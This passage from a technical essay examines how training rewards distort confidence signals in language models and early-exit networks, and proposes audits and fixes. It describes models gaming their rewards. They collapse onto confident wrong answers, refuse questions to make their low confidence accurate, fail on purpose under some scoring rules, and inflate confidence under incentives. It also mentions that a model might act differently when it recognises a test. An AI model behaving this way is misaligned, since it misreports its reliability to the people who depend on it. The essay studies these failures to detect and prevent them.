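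That last reward is close to a real stopping signal. The exponential of the average log probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which Hosseini and colleagues used to decide when to stop, though they computed it only on a trial answer. In the example, the repeated phrase raises this mean from 0.61 to 0.78.

Self-certainty can also rise without the top candidate becoming more likely. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Moving almost all of the third candidate's probability to the second, which gives 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, raises self-certainty from 1.27 to 2.77. Self-certainty nevertheless degraded slowly in the experiments, as did majority voting, which uses only final answers and so doesn't directly reward repetition or brevity.

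### Why accuracy rises and then falls

These rewards work at first. With majority voting, the model matched or beat a version trained on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. But with further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues tuned four training settings for the five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

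They explain the pattern with a theorem about majority voting. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a question. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by *e* to the power 1/β. With β = 1, *p* would rise from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real training takes one small step per round, so *p* still grows, but more slowly.

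This formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Accuracy on a question climbs towards 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and falls to zero if it is wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore improve early in training whenever the model's most common answers are right more often than not, but the confidence that training adds is justified only on the questions where they are right.

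The researchers trained the model on 25 problems separately, with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model became more confident but its top answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

The theorem explains only part of the collapse. It assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes, so accuracy should level off at the share of questions where that answer was initially right. In practice, accuracy fell much further. In a test of seven models under aggressive settings, the majority-vote reward agreed with the correct reward less than 1% of the time after 14 to 195 steps.

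The model probably collapses because all questions share the same weights. When the researchers trained on 32 or 128 problems, it didn't collapse within 600 steps, but with 512 or more it did. They suggest that a small set of problems changes the model only locally, while a large set shifts its behavior everywhere.

In a variant of this test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, and the samples agreed more and more. Yet the model's accuracy on separate competition problems improved. Benchmark scores can therefore rise while agreement becomes an entirely misleading stopping signal on some inputs.

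### The same rewards on programming problems

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, repeated this kind of experiment on 6,753 programming problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tested four rewards: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with rewards based on running its programs against test cases.

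All four rewards are divided by the length of the response, so they don't directly favor shorter responses. Responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while the copy trained on test cases still wrote about 5,300. Cutting the uncertain parts of a chain of thought raises its average certainty, and the density of reasoning-related tokens fell by more than half. Accuracy under the self-certainty reward fell from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200, but someone who looked only at response length could mistake the reduction of at least 85% for a network learning to stop early.

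With 16 samples per problem and at least 150 steps, the other three rewards led to the opposite extreme. Responses grew to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, with almost no randomness left. Whether responses shrank or filled the limit therefore depended not only on the reward formula but also on settings such as the number of samples.

After training on self-certainty, correct and incorrect programs both had higher certainty scores, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained on test cases. An operator could correct for a uniform rise in certainty by raising the stopping threshold, but no threshold can restore the lost difference between right and wrong answers.

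Rewarding confidence had some success early in training. Token-level entropy reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that training on test cases reached by step 100. A model trained on self-certainty for 50 steps and then on test cases reached 15.1%, so the early phase did no lasting harm and needed no test cases. Switching after 105 steps instead gave 12.0%.

The best result came from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. It scored 41.5% on one set of programming problems when trained with self-certainty as the reward, against 34.6% when trained with test cases, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer set, the two methods scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

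A control experiment makes these gains harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards, which contain no information about the answer. It scored 15.2% on the first set of programming problems, compared with 14.5% when trained with the best of the four confidence rewards under the same settings. They also ran this control on a 7-billion-parameter model, but not on Qwen3-4B, where confidence did best, so it is unclear how much of that model's gain came from rewarding confidence in particular.

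### Confidence that falls instead of rising

Training can reward accurate confidence rather than high confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models that state the probability of a right answer before they answer, so that a system can decide early whether to send the question elsewhere. In *Confidence Before Answering*, the reward for that probability is a Brier score, which compares it with the share of the model's sampled answers that are right.

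In one test they trained a model first for correct answers and then for this confidence reward alone. The reward rose and the responses became very short. When asked to find *x* so that the vectors (2, 1) and (*x*, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context, although the answer is −2. On a trigonometry question it gave a confidence of 0.005 and called the instruction unclear.

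A proper score didn't prevent this because the model produces the outcome it forecasts. Suppose it can't tell two questions apart and reports 0.5 for both, though it would answer one correctly 20% of the time and the other 80%. It loses 0.09 on each, plus a further loss from random variation in the sampled answers. If it refuses both, its success rate is exactly zero, so it can report zero and lose nothing.

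The stated confidence was accurate in these cases, so they are not distortion in the sense used here. Training changed the answers to fit the signal. Such a model would do very well on a calibration test, but a system that used its confidence to route questions would send every one of them elsewhere. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by also rewarding correct answers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction*, describe a case in which the signal itself drifts towards zero. Their network, built for the video platform Kuaishou, predicts how long a user will watch a video, expressed as a position between 0 and 1 among videos of the same length. A second output, the confidence *c*, mixes the prediction *p* with the true value *y* during training:

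> *p*′ = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *y*.

The loss is computed on the mixture, so it is ½(*p*′ − *y*)², which equals ½*c*²(*p* − *y*)². If the prediction is 0.6 and the truth is 0.8, the loss is 0.02 with *c* = 1, 0.005 with *c* = 0.5, and zero with *c* = 0. Lower confidence always lowers the loss, unless the prediction is already perfect. This is the under-reporting case from the two-step example with an unpenalized second step, since low confidence brings in the right answer without a penalty.

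It also slows learning of the prediction, because the gradient reaching *p* is proportional to the square of *c*. At a confidence of 0.1, this learning is a hundredth as fast as at 1.

The designers therefore added a term that penalizes low confidence, −λ log *c*. Confidence then settles at √λ divided by the size of the error, capped at 1. With λ = 0.01, an error of 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.5 and an error of 0.4 gives 0.25. With a large λ, confidence goes to 1 for every input. This happened in one of their two networks, which performed best with λ = 16. In the other, the best λ was 0.1 and confidence averaged about 0.5. Confidence thus depends heavily on the λ the designers chose, and it isn't a probability of being right.

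The drift to zero follows from the formula, but the experimental evidence for it is indirect. With very small values of λ (the smallest tested was 0.001), the network ranked videos worse than one without a confidence output, as it would if it had stopped learning. At better values of λ, average confidence dropped at the start of training and then recovered. In a five-day online test, the version with the added term raised watch time by about 0.3%, so a signal like this can help training even though it is a poor measure of confidence. The deployed system doesn't run the confidence output.

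### An older case: equation solvers

Research from 2020 and 2021 on neural differential equations offers a case where the signal does control the amount of computation. These networks have no fixed number of layers. The network gives the rate at which a state changes, and a numerical solver follows the change in steps. At each step, many solvers calculate the new state with two formulas of different accuracy and use the gap between the results to estimate the error. The solver accepts the step if the gap is small, and can then try a longer one, but retries with a shorter step if the gap is large. The error estimate is thus an uncertainty signal that determines how often the network runs.

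*Opening the Blackbox* (Pal, Ma and colleagues, 2021) added the solver's error estimates to the training loss. On handwritten digits, the solver ran the network 177 times per prediction instead of 253, and accuracy fell from 97.94% to 97.32%. On records of intensive-care patients, the number of runs fell from 733 to 287 with almost no change in the test loss. A later version, *Locally Regularized Neural Differential Equations* (Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas, 2023), applied the penalty only at random points in time and cut the number of runs to between 56% and 73% of its former value.

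This penalty can make the problem itself easier. For digit recognition, only the start and end of the path matter, so the network can learn a smoother path that a solver can follow in fewer steps, and the error estimate falls because the actual error does. Pal and colleagues warn that this freedom to change the path is harmful when the aim is to learn the laws of a physical system from measurements. The penalty would then damp fast oscillations that are really in the system.

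The estimated error can also be low when the actual error is not. Suppose a solver takes one step from time 0 to time 1 and evaluates the rate of change only at times 0, 0.5 and 1. If the rate is sin²(2π*t*), it is zero at all three points. Any two formulas that use only these points then give a change of zero, so the estimated error is zero, although the true change is 0.5.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found that networks can come to depend on a solver's errors even without a penalty. They trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and two artificial datasets, using solvers with different fixed step sizes. When they tested each network with the solver it had trained with, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. When they switched to a more exact solver, networks trained with small steps kept their accuracy,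 but those trained with large steps lost much of it because they had adapted to the errors of the solver used in training. The researchers saw a similar change, depending on the error tolerance, with solvers that adjust their step size automatically.

Neither team tested a network trained with the penalty on a different solver, so these results don't show whether the penalty hides errors in practice. Pal and colleagues used a strict error tolerance, about one part in 100 million, which makes a large hidden error unlikely in their experiments. But accuracy measured only with the training solver can't show whether the problem became easier or an error is hidden, which is why a comparison with a more exact solver is useful. Ott and colleagues built this comparison into training. Every 50 training steps, their algorithm checks one batch with a more exact solver and shortens the training solver's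 step if accuracy drops markedly.

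## How to test a system for distorted confidence

Ott and colleagues could check an equation solver against a more exact one. There is no such reference for the confidence of a classifier or language model, so an audit has to combine several comparisons, each of which can mislead on its own. The audit applies only to signals that people read as the probability that an answer is right, so it does not cover the failure-prediction score of Kubaty and colleagues.

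In a hypothetical case, an image classifier stops at layer 5 if its confidence is at least 0.90 and otherwise runs all twelve layers. Its training objective combined a Brier score on its final confidence with a penalty for running layers 6 to 12. An auditor runs the classifier on 10,000 labelled images not used in training, records its confidence at layer 5, and sorts the values into bins 0.02 wide. Each bin near the threshold holds about 200 values, except the bin from 0.90 to 0.92, which holds 900. The classifier's answers in that bin are correct 72% of the time.

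Chance cannot explain the 72%. A proportion *p* measured on *n* independent answers has a standard error, the typical error from using a limited sample, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 1.5 percentage points. A calibrated signal would be right at least 90% of the time, so the 72% is at least 12 standard errors too low. The auditor also chose this bin before looking at the data, because the threshold lies there. A search of all 50 bins for an odd one would probably find one that was odd by chance.

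So the signal is miscalibrated. The five tests below help to establish whether the reward for stopping caused it.

### 1. Compare with a network trained without the charge

The auditor trains a second network with the same design, data and settings but no penalty for compute, then compares the two networks' calibration at the step where each stops. Suppose this matched network gets 170 of the 200 images in the bin right (85%) and reports an average confidence of 0.91. It is then overconfident by 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for the penalized network. The difference is 13 points with a standard error of 2.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 19 points.

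That interval accounts only for the choice of images. Networks trained in the same way from different random starts also differ in overconfidence, so the auditor needs several of each kind. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of 4 points across starts, comparing one network of each kind gives a standard error of 5.7 points from this source alone. Comparing five of each reduces it to 2.5 points.

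Extra overconfidence in the charged networks points to distortion, but the charge could also cause it indirectly by making layer 5 less accurate, which would give the network more wrong answers to be overconfident about. The auditor can check this by comparing accuracy at layer 5 over all 10,000 images. If it is about 60% for both networks, lower accuracy does not explain the extra overconfidence. The two networks also need the same number of checks, since repeated checking selects high readings even when nothing rewards them.

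Africa and Ting used this design to test a reward on confidence, with the same self-grading prompt in both conditions. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports a version that needs no retraining. A language model stated its confidence on mathematics questions, both when asked directly and in a delegation game with incentives to signal confidence. Its overconfidence doubled in the game, from 0.096 to 0.192. Among reports of 0.90 or above, accuracy was 86.8% outside the game and 74.0% inside it, though the average report was nearly the same. This test measures how a model responds to incentives in its prompt, which may differ from how training has changed it. For early exits trained with a compute penalty, the matched comparison is still a proposal.

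### 2. Force the network to continue

The auditor now overrides the stop and runs the 900 images through layers 6 to 12. Suppose 170 answers change: 115 from wrong to right, 25 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rises from 72% to 82%. Because the images are the same before and after, the sampling error of this gain, 1.3 points, comes only from the 140 answers whose correctness changed.

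A gain from continuing is normal at any threshold below certainty. Even with an undistorted signal, many answers will be wrong at a threshold of 0.70, and further computation will correct some of them. The change in the gain as confidence rises is better evidence of distortion. In the 480 chains of thought that Hosseini and colleagues examined, the gain fell as confidence rose, and a jump just above the threshold would break that pattern. In the invented audit, continuing gains 4 points in the bin below the threshold, 10 in the suspicious bin just above it and 2 in the next.

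A small gain from running the network past its stopping point doesn't show that its confidence signal is undistorted. Training rewards overstated confidence where further computation adds little, and if the network learned to stop early, its later steps may be undertrained. The test therefore measures how much stopping hurts performance, but it is weak evidence about why the network stopped.

Researchers have used forced continuation widely on reasoning models, and their results show several ways to get it wrong:

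- **Comparing different chains.** Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied six reasoning models whose accuracy could fall as the token budget grew. The fall came from a change in which chains were still running. Those chains kept or improved their answers, so an auditor has to follow the same chains throughout.
- **Starting only from right answers.** Zhou and colleagues also took all 379 points at which a small model held a correct answer and found that continuing lost 3.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. A right answer can only stay right or become wrong, so a full audit must include wrong answers too.
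- **Ignoring chains that hit the limit.** One agreement rule tested by Mo and colleagues made 216 stops on answers that the model later abandoned. In 155 cases it blocked a correction, and in 16 it saved a right answer that the model would have lost. Counting unfinished chains as wrong raised the 16 to 57.
- **Recording the wrong answer.** In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned until four successive answers agreed. Returning that answer cost 13.7 points compared with continuing. Ending the reasoning there and letting the model write its answer cost only 3.9. The auditor should record whatever the deployed system would return.

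Sampling error is also larger than it looks when a model answers each question many times, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the 900 answers came from 45 questions with 20 attempts each, the standard error of 1.5 points could be up to 4.5 times larger. *VERS* accounts for this by computing its intervals over questions instead of single answers. One continuation per question is also a noisy measurement. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that the effect of the later reasoning varied substantially across the 16 chains it sampled for each question.

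### 3. Look for reports bunched above the threshold

The two-step case implies that false reports will gather at the threshold. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes near the edge of a tax bracket. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, explains that a spike there is compelling evidence of some response to the tax if incomes would otherwise have been spread smoothly.

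School exams with a pass mark are a closer analogy to a confidence threshold. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York exams that teachers graded in their own schools. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to measure how many scores were missing just below the marks and how many extra there were at or just above them. They estimated that teachers had raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short.

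The simplest formal test counts observations on each side of the cutoff. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) compares it to a coin flip: in a narrow enough window, each observation should be about equally likely to fall on either side. If 200 reports fall below the threshold and 900 above, the expected count on each side is 550 with a standard error of about 17, so the observed counts are 21 standard errors from an even split. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, allows for a sloping distribution by fitting the histogram separately on each side and testing whether the two curves meet at the cutoff. McCrary found no jump in the vote shares of elections to the US House of Representatives, but a clear one in votes on bills, where members can coordinate.

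Bunching also shows roughly how many reports moved and how far. If the normal count is 200, there are 700 extra reports, with a standard error of about 33. If the 200 ordinary answers were right 85% of the time, as in the matched network, they account for 170 of the bin's 648 right answers. The other 700 images account for 478, an accuracy of 68%. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.90 when the true chance is 0.68 raises the expected loss by about 0.05. If the charge for layers 6 to 12 had been only 0.02, avoiding it would not have offset that increase, unless the later layers made the answers worse or the network was much more accurate on its training images.

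The 700 images must also be missing from somewhere else in the histogram. The bin just below the threshold still holds 200, so there is no visible gap. Suppose the matched network averages 247 reports per bin between 0.60 and 0.90, where the charged network has 200. Over 15 bins, the difference is about 700. Such a broad shift is plausible in a network that uses the same weights for every input, but it would not be visible in the charged network's histogram alone. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) makes the general point that different strengths of response, combined with different underlying distributions, can produce exactly the same observed pattern.

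Reports can also pile up just above the threshold for several innocent reasons. If the signal climbs slowly, reports recorded at the moment of stopping always gather there. With a threshold of 0.90, an honest signal that rises by 0.01 at each check will always be between 0.90 and 0.91 when the network stops. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe a similar problem in exams that only failing students may retake. The retakes distort the scores around the pass mark even though no student controls the score. To avoid this, Dee and colleagues used only first attempts. For an early-exit network, the auditor should run all inputs to the same fixed step and compare the reports there.

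Language models also state some confidence values more often than others. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 answered 95 in 42.1% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68.4%. A cluster of answers at 90 may therefore be unrelated to a threshold of 0.90. To check whether a threshold caused the cluster, an auditor can look for similar clusters at values with no threshold, and can use an unusual threshold such as 0.87 in the retraining described next.

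A density test can also miss distortion. McCrary's example is a teacher who moves as many scores down across the cutoff as up, which leaves the counts on each side unchanged. An early-exit network can produce the same balance if training rewards over-reporting on some inputs and under-reporting on others. A smooth stopping rule shifts nearly every report a little, so it may leave no pile-up for the test to detect. Density tests are standard in economics, but applying them to confidence signals is a proposal.

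### 4. Change the threshold or the charge and retrain

If the threshold caused the pile, the pile should move when the threshold moves. The New York exams provided a similar natural experiment. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state stopped schools from re-scoring exams just below the pass mark, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

The auditor retrains the classifier with a threshold of 0.80 and gets these invented results:

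| Training | Reports from 0.80 to 0.82 | Reports from 0.90 to 0.92 | Accuracy at layer 5, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, threshold 0.90 | 200 | 900 | 59.8% |
| Charge, threshold 0.80 | 840 | 210 | 60.1% |
| No charge | 247 | 200 | 59.8% |

The cluster of confidence values moved with the threshold. Accuracy at layer 5 differs by 0.3 points, less than the standard error of 0.5 points on each figure, so the network didn't become better or worse at the task. The cluster's shift is the strongest evidence of the five because ordinary overconfidence wouldn't be expected to follow the threshold.

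Changing the penalty on computation is harder to interpret. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that a larger length penalty made a reasoning model's responses shorten faster and its training accuracy fall faster. Reported confidence could then change because the answers changed, rather than because the penalty distorted it. Testers have to measure accuracy at a fixed layer or number of tokens to exclude the effect of less computation.

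A system with undistorted confidence can also respond to a changed threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a model trained to answer or abstain according to a confidence target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A distorted signal would meet the higher target without this gain in accuracy. Models trained with three other methods hardly responded to the target. If reported confidence doesn't change after retraining, the reason may therefore be only that the training method failed to pick up the new threshold.

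An auditor with several retrained versions can also check whether false reports begin where the arithmetic predicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested such a prediction for bluffing by retraining a model at different ratios between two payoffs. A model with a success rate of 0.86 should turn dishonest when the ratio falls below 1/0.86, or about 1.16. The model was dishonest at 0.60 but stayed honest at 1.10, slightly below the predicted point. Some runs near the boundary turned dishonest, then became honest again because the model got better at the task. The prediction uses the success rate from before training, so an auditor should expect only approximate agreement. Nobody appears to have run this test on an early-exit threshold.

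### 5. Compare with an outside estimate

The last test compares the system's reported confidence with an estimate that the reward did not shape. For a language model, the auditor can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calls this consistency sampling. The runs have to be separate, unlike repeated checks along one chain of reasoning.

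A classifier gives the same answer every time, so the auditor instead trains a probe to predict whether the answer is right. The probe reads the activations at layer 5 of a frozen copy of the network and learns from 5,000 other labelled images. Suppose its estimates match accuracy in the matched network, and on the 900 suspicious images they average 0.73, with about 200 images near 0.90 and the rest mostly between 0.50 and 0.85. Bunching gave only a total, but the probe indicates which images have false reports. The probe also shows that the network still contains the information for a better estimate. After training, the probe needs no labels, so an operator can run it on live inputs.

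Two confidence measures can disagree without distortion. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities of their tokens on the same questions. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above the token-based measure and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. A test for distortion should therefore check how much wider the gap between the two measures is in the charged network than in the matched one.

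Close agreement between a network's confidence and the estimates from fresh samples or a probe doesn't prove that the confidence is undistorted. The samples can all give the same wrong answer, especially after training that rewarded agreement, and a probe can inherit the errors of the network it reads. Sampling and probes are established methods, but comparing the system with a matched network to detect distortion is a proposal.

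### What the audit cannot settle

A test covers only the kinds of inputs that the auditor chose. If the auditor examines 10,000 independent inputs and finds no false confidence reports, the true rate of false reports on inputs of the same kind is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The network could still inflate its confidence on a kind of image that the set doesn't contain, such as photographs taken at night, and a larger sample from the same source wouldn't reveal this.

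Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if no reward depends on the grades. Such a model could also behave differently when it recognises a test. A matched network trained without the penalty on computation might do the same, so comparing the two would show no difference.

An audit of this size also can't detect small distortions. Detecting an error of one percentage point in a signal near 0.90, at three standard errors, takes about 8,100 answers in the relevant bin, and a normal bin in the invented network has 200.

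An outside auditor who has only the finished system can force it to continue, examine its confidence reports for bunching and compare them with other estimates. These tests can show that the confidence is wrong and that stopping based on it is harmful. To attribute the error to the training reward, the auditor also needs the retrained networks, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. A jump in the distribution of reports doesn't identify its cause, as *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) notes about density tests in general.

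## Ways to remove the incentive and what each costs

Raising the threshold on a distorted signal helps only until the next round of training, so a lasting fix has to change either the training objective or the way it influences the signal.

### Blocking the gradient

Some image networks have a small extra output, called a head, that estimates how wrong the network's answer is. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) trained such a head to predict the classification loss on each image. In an older version of the method, training the head also changed the layers it shared with the classifier. The two tasks required conflicting changes to those layers, so training had to end early to limit the damage to classification.

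The fix is a stop-gradient, an instruction in the training code that lets numbers pass forward through a point in the network but blocks gradients from passing back. The head still reads the output of the shared layers, but its errors now change only its own weights. A second stop-gradient, already in the older version, is applied to the loss that the head predicts, so training cannot make the prediction easier by changing the answers. This second stop-gradient would have blocked the shortcut Li and colleagues found, where a model made its low confidence accurate by refusing questions.

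After the repair, the share of images whose nearest neighbor in the network's internal representation belonged to the same class rose by 0.065. The head's ability to flag errors changed by 0.021, with a spread between runs of 0.030, so it at least did not get worse. Training also became faster because the shared layers no longer change, so engineers can compute their outputs once and store them. This cut the training time for one large network's head from 18 days to under two and a half hours.

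These blocks protect the answer from the signal. An early-exit network with a compute penalty also needs a block in the other direction, where the signal enters the stopping decision, so that the penalty cannot push the signal up. Kirchhof and colleagues did not need one because their network had no stopping rule.

The drawback is that the charge can no longer teach the network to stop sooner through the confidence signal. This may matter little, since the Tiny Recursive Model learned to stop sooner without any charge. A designer who still wants the charge to shape the stopping decision can use two outputs: a halting score trained with the charge, and a confidence output trained only on whether the answer was right. Operators then have to read the confidence output and ignore the halting score.

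A head that cannot change the shared layers can use only the information they already contain. Kirchhof and colleagues found that their head's scores rose when they blurred an image or covered part of it, but hardly responded to how unfamiliar the image was. They had also switched to training the head on pairs of images, rewarding it for ranking the harder one higher. The resulting scores order images by difficulty but are not probabilities, so a threshold of 0.90 would mean nothing without further calibration.

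### Separate rewards for separate tokens

When a language model states its confidence, the same weights produce the answer and the number, with no separate head for confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the two in the training objective. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A mask assigns each token to one of the two parts, so that the reward for a right answer applies only to the reasoning tokens and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to the confidence tokens.

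The experiments used Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. Overconfidence was the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only the groups of answers where confidence was higher. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained only for right answers had an accuracy of 40.0% and an overconfidence of 0.510. With the masks, accuracy was 41.6% and overconfidence was 0.212. Over five sets of mathematics problems, removing the separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised the expected calibration error from 0.128 to 0.258.

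Their explanation is that the two aims conflict in an overconfident model. Confidence tends to be higher on right answers, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high.

Like the plain-distance score described earlier, the confidence reward itself favors reports that are too extreme. It is the plain distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. Suppose that share is 0.7 and the mix is half and half. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its attempts are right, the report with the smallest expected distance is 0.85, not 0.70. For a question it solves 30% of the time, the best report is 0.15, not 0.30.

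Masks also leave an indirect path open, because every update changes weights that both parts use. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write an answer and then a verdict on it, with a separate term in the objective for the verdict. In a safety test, where the model judged whether its own text was safe, training the verdict raised the share of safe text from 91.1% to 94.6%, although the model wrote the text before the verdict. By the same path, a compute penalty on the reasoning tokens could shift the confidence that follows them, even with a mask.

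In the same work, a model trained mostly on examples with the verdict "safe" learned to give that verdict almost every time. It called fewer than 10% of texts unsafe on a test set that was half unsafe. The researchers solved this by training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. For confidence in mathematics, they similarly used a Brier reward to score one right and one wrong solution per problem. Their 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell to 0.107, compared with 0.195 for a model trained only on right answers, and accuracy did not suffer. But equal numbers also teach the model that half of all solutions are wrong. If 90% are right in use, this training should make its reported confidence too low, so a confidence threshold would stop it later than necessary.

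### Scoring confidence without rewarding wrong answers

A score can also make a false report unprofitable, but it has to reward right answers too, or a model can do well by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. The model answers and states a confidence *c*. It earns *f*(*c*) if the answer is right and *g*(*c*) if it is wrong. The researchers call the pair non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

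- *f* rises with *c* and *g* falls, so confidence pays on right answers and costs on wrong ones.
- The score is proper.
- An honest model earns more when its chance of being right is higher.

The third condition ensures that effort is rewarded, and ordinary proper scores lack it. The researchers prove a simple test for all three conditions. The ratios *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* must be equal and negative for every *c*, and *f* must be at least as large as *g* when *c* is near zero.

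Take a reward of 1 for a right answer minus *k* times the Brier score:

> *f*(*c*) = 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)², *g*(*c*) = −*kc*².

Both ratios equal −2*k*, so the score is proper for any positive *k*. At zero confidence, *f* is 1 − *k* and *g* is 0, so the last part of the test requires *k* ≤ 1. An honest model scores *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, while a model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports zero confidence scores 0.

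| True chance of being right | Honest reward, Brier score alone | Honest reward, *k* = 2 | Honest reward, *k* = 1 | Wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0 |

Failing on purpose is always better with the Brier score alone. With *k* = 2, it is better on any question the model would get right less than half the time, and with *k* = 1 it is never better.

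Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model mostly followed this arithmetic. One task was to answer questions from a set of source texts, two of which the researchers had removed at random, so some questions were much harder than others. The model got these percentages right:

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| *k* = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
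| *k* = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With *k* = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. With the same reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but by less than half a point on another. A test on a single dataset can therefore miss a flaw that is evident from the formula.

The third condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy. Another reward that passed the test, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easy problems of one mathematics set. An operator of an early-exit system might otherwise like that bias, because an overconfident signal ends the computation too early, while an underconfident one only wastes some computation.

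The evidence on the *k* = 1 reward is mixed. When Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. The loss over all five mathematics sets was 0.9 points, though accuracy on one set of programming problems fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

### Why the guarantee fails when the report controls computation

The proof by Tan, Lin and colleagues assumes that the chance of being right stays fixed as the reported confidence varies. In an early-exit network, the reported confidence affects both that chance and the compute charge.

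Under the *k* = 1 reward, a network that reports *r* when its true chance of being correct is *p* earns *p*² − (*r* − *p*)² on average. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, the first answer has a 0.80 chance of being correct, and a second step would raise that chance to 0.85 but reduce the reward by 0.12. An honest report of 0.80 leads to the second step and earns 0.85² − 0.12 = 0.60. A false report of 0.90 stops the network and earns 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63. Training therefore favors the false report, even though the reward meets all three conditions.

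Removing the penalty for computation doesn't solve the problem, because the network can still get extra computation by under-reporting its confidence. Suppose a second step would raise its chance of being correct from 0.92 to 0.98. An honest first report earns an expected score of 0.85, while a report below 0.90 makes the network continue and raises the expected score to 0.96. The same condition that makes effort worthwhile causes this, because it rewards the network for computing more. Each report needs a score whether or not the network stops there, as the theory of decision-dependent scoring requires.

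### Continuing at random

A designer can remove the incentive by running a small random share of inputs through the whole network, regardless of the confidence signal, and training the signal only on those inputs. The signal can't change how much computation these inputs get, so it can't change the chance that an answer is right, and an ordinary proper scoring rule works. At layer 5 and at each later exit, the training code compares the confidence with whether the answer at that exit was right.

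Forcing some inputs to continue and scoring the first report on them may not remove the incentive if the rest of the objective stays the same. In the two-step case with a charge of 0.10, reporting 0.90 for an answer with a true chance of 0.70 gave a loss 0.01 lower than the honest report did. Suppose training forces 5% of inputs to continue. The false report then lowers the loss by 0.01 on 95% of inputs and raises it by 0.04 on the other 5%. Averaged over all inputs, that is a decrease of 0.0095 and an increase of 0.0020, so the false report still has the lower loss.

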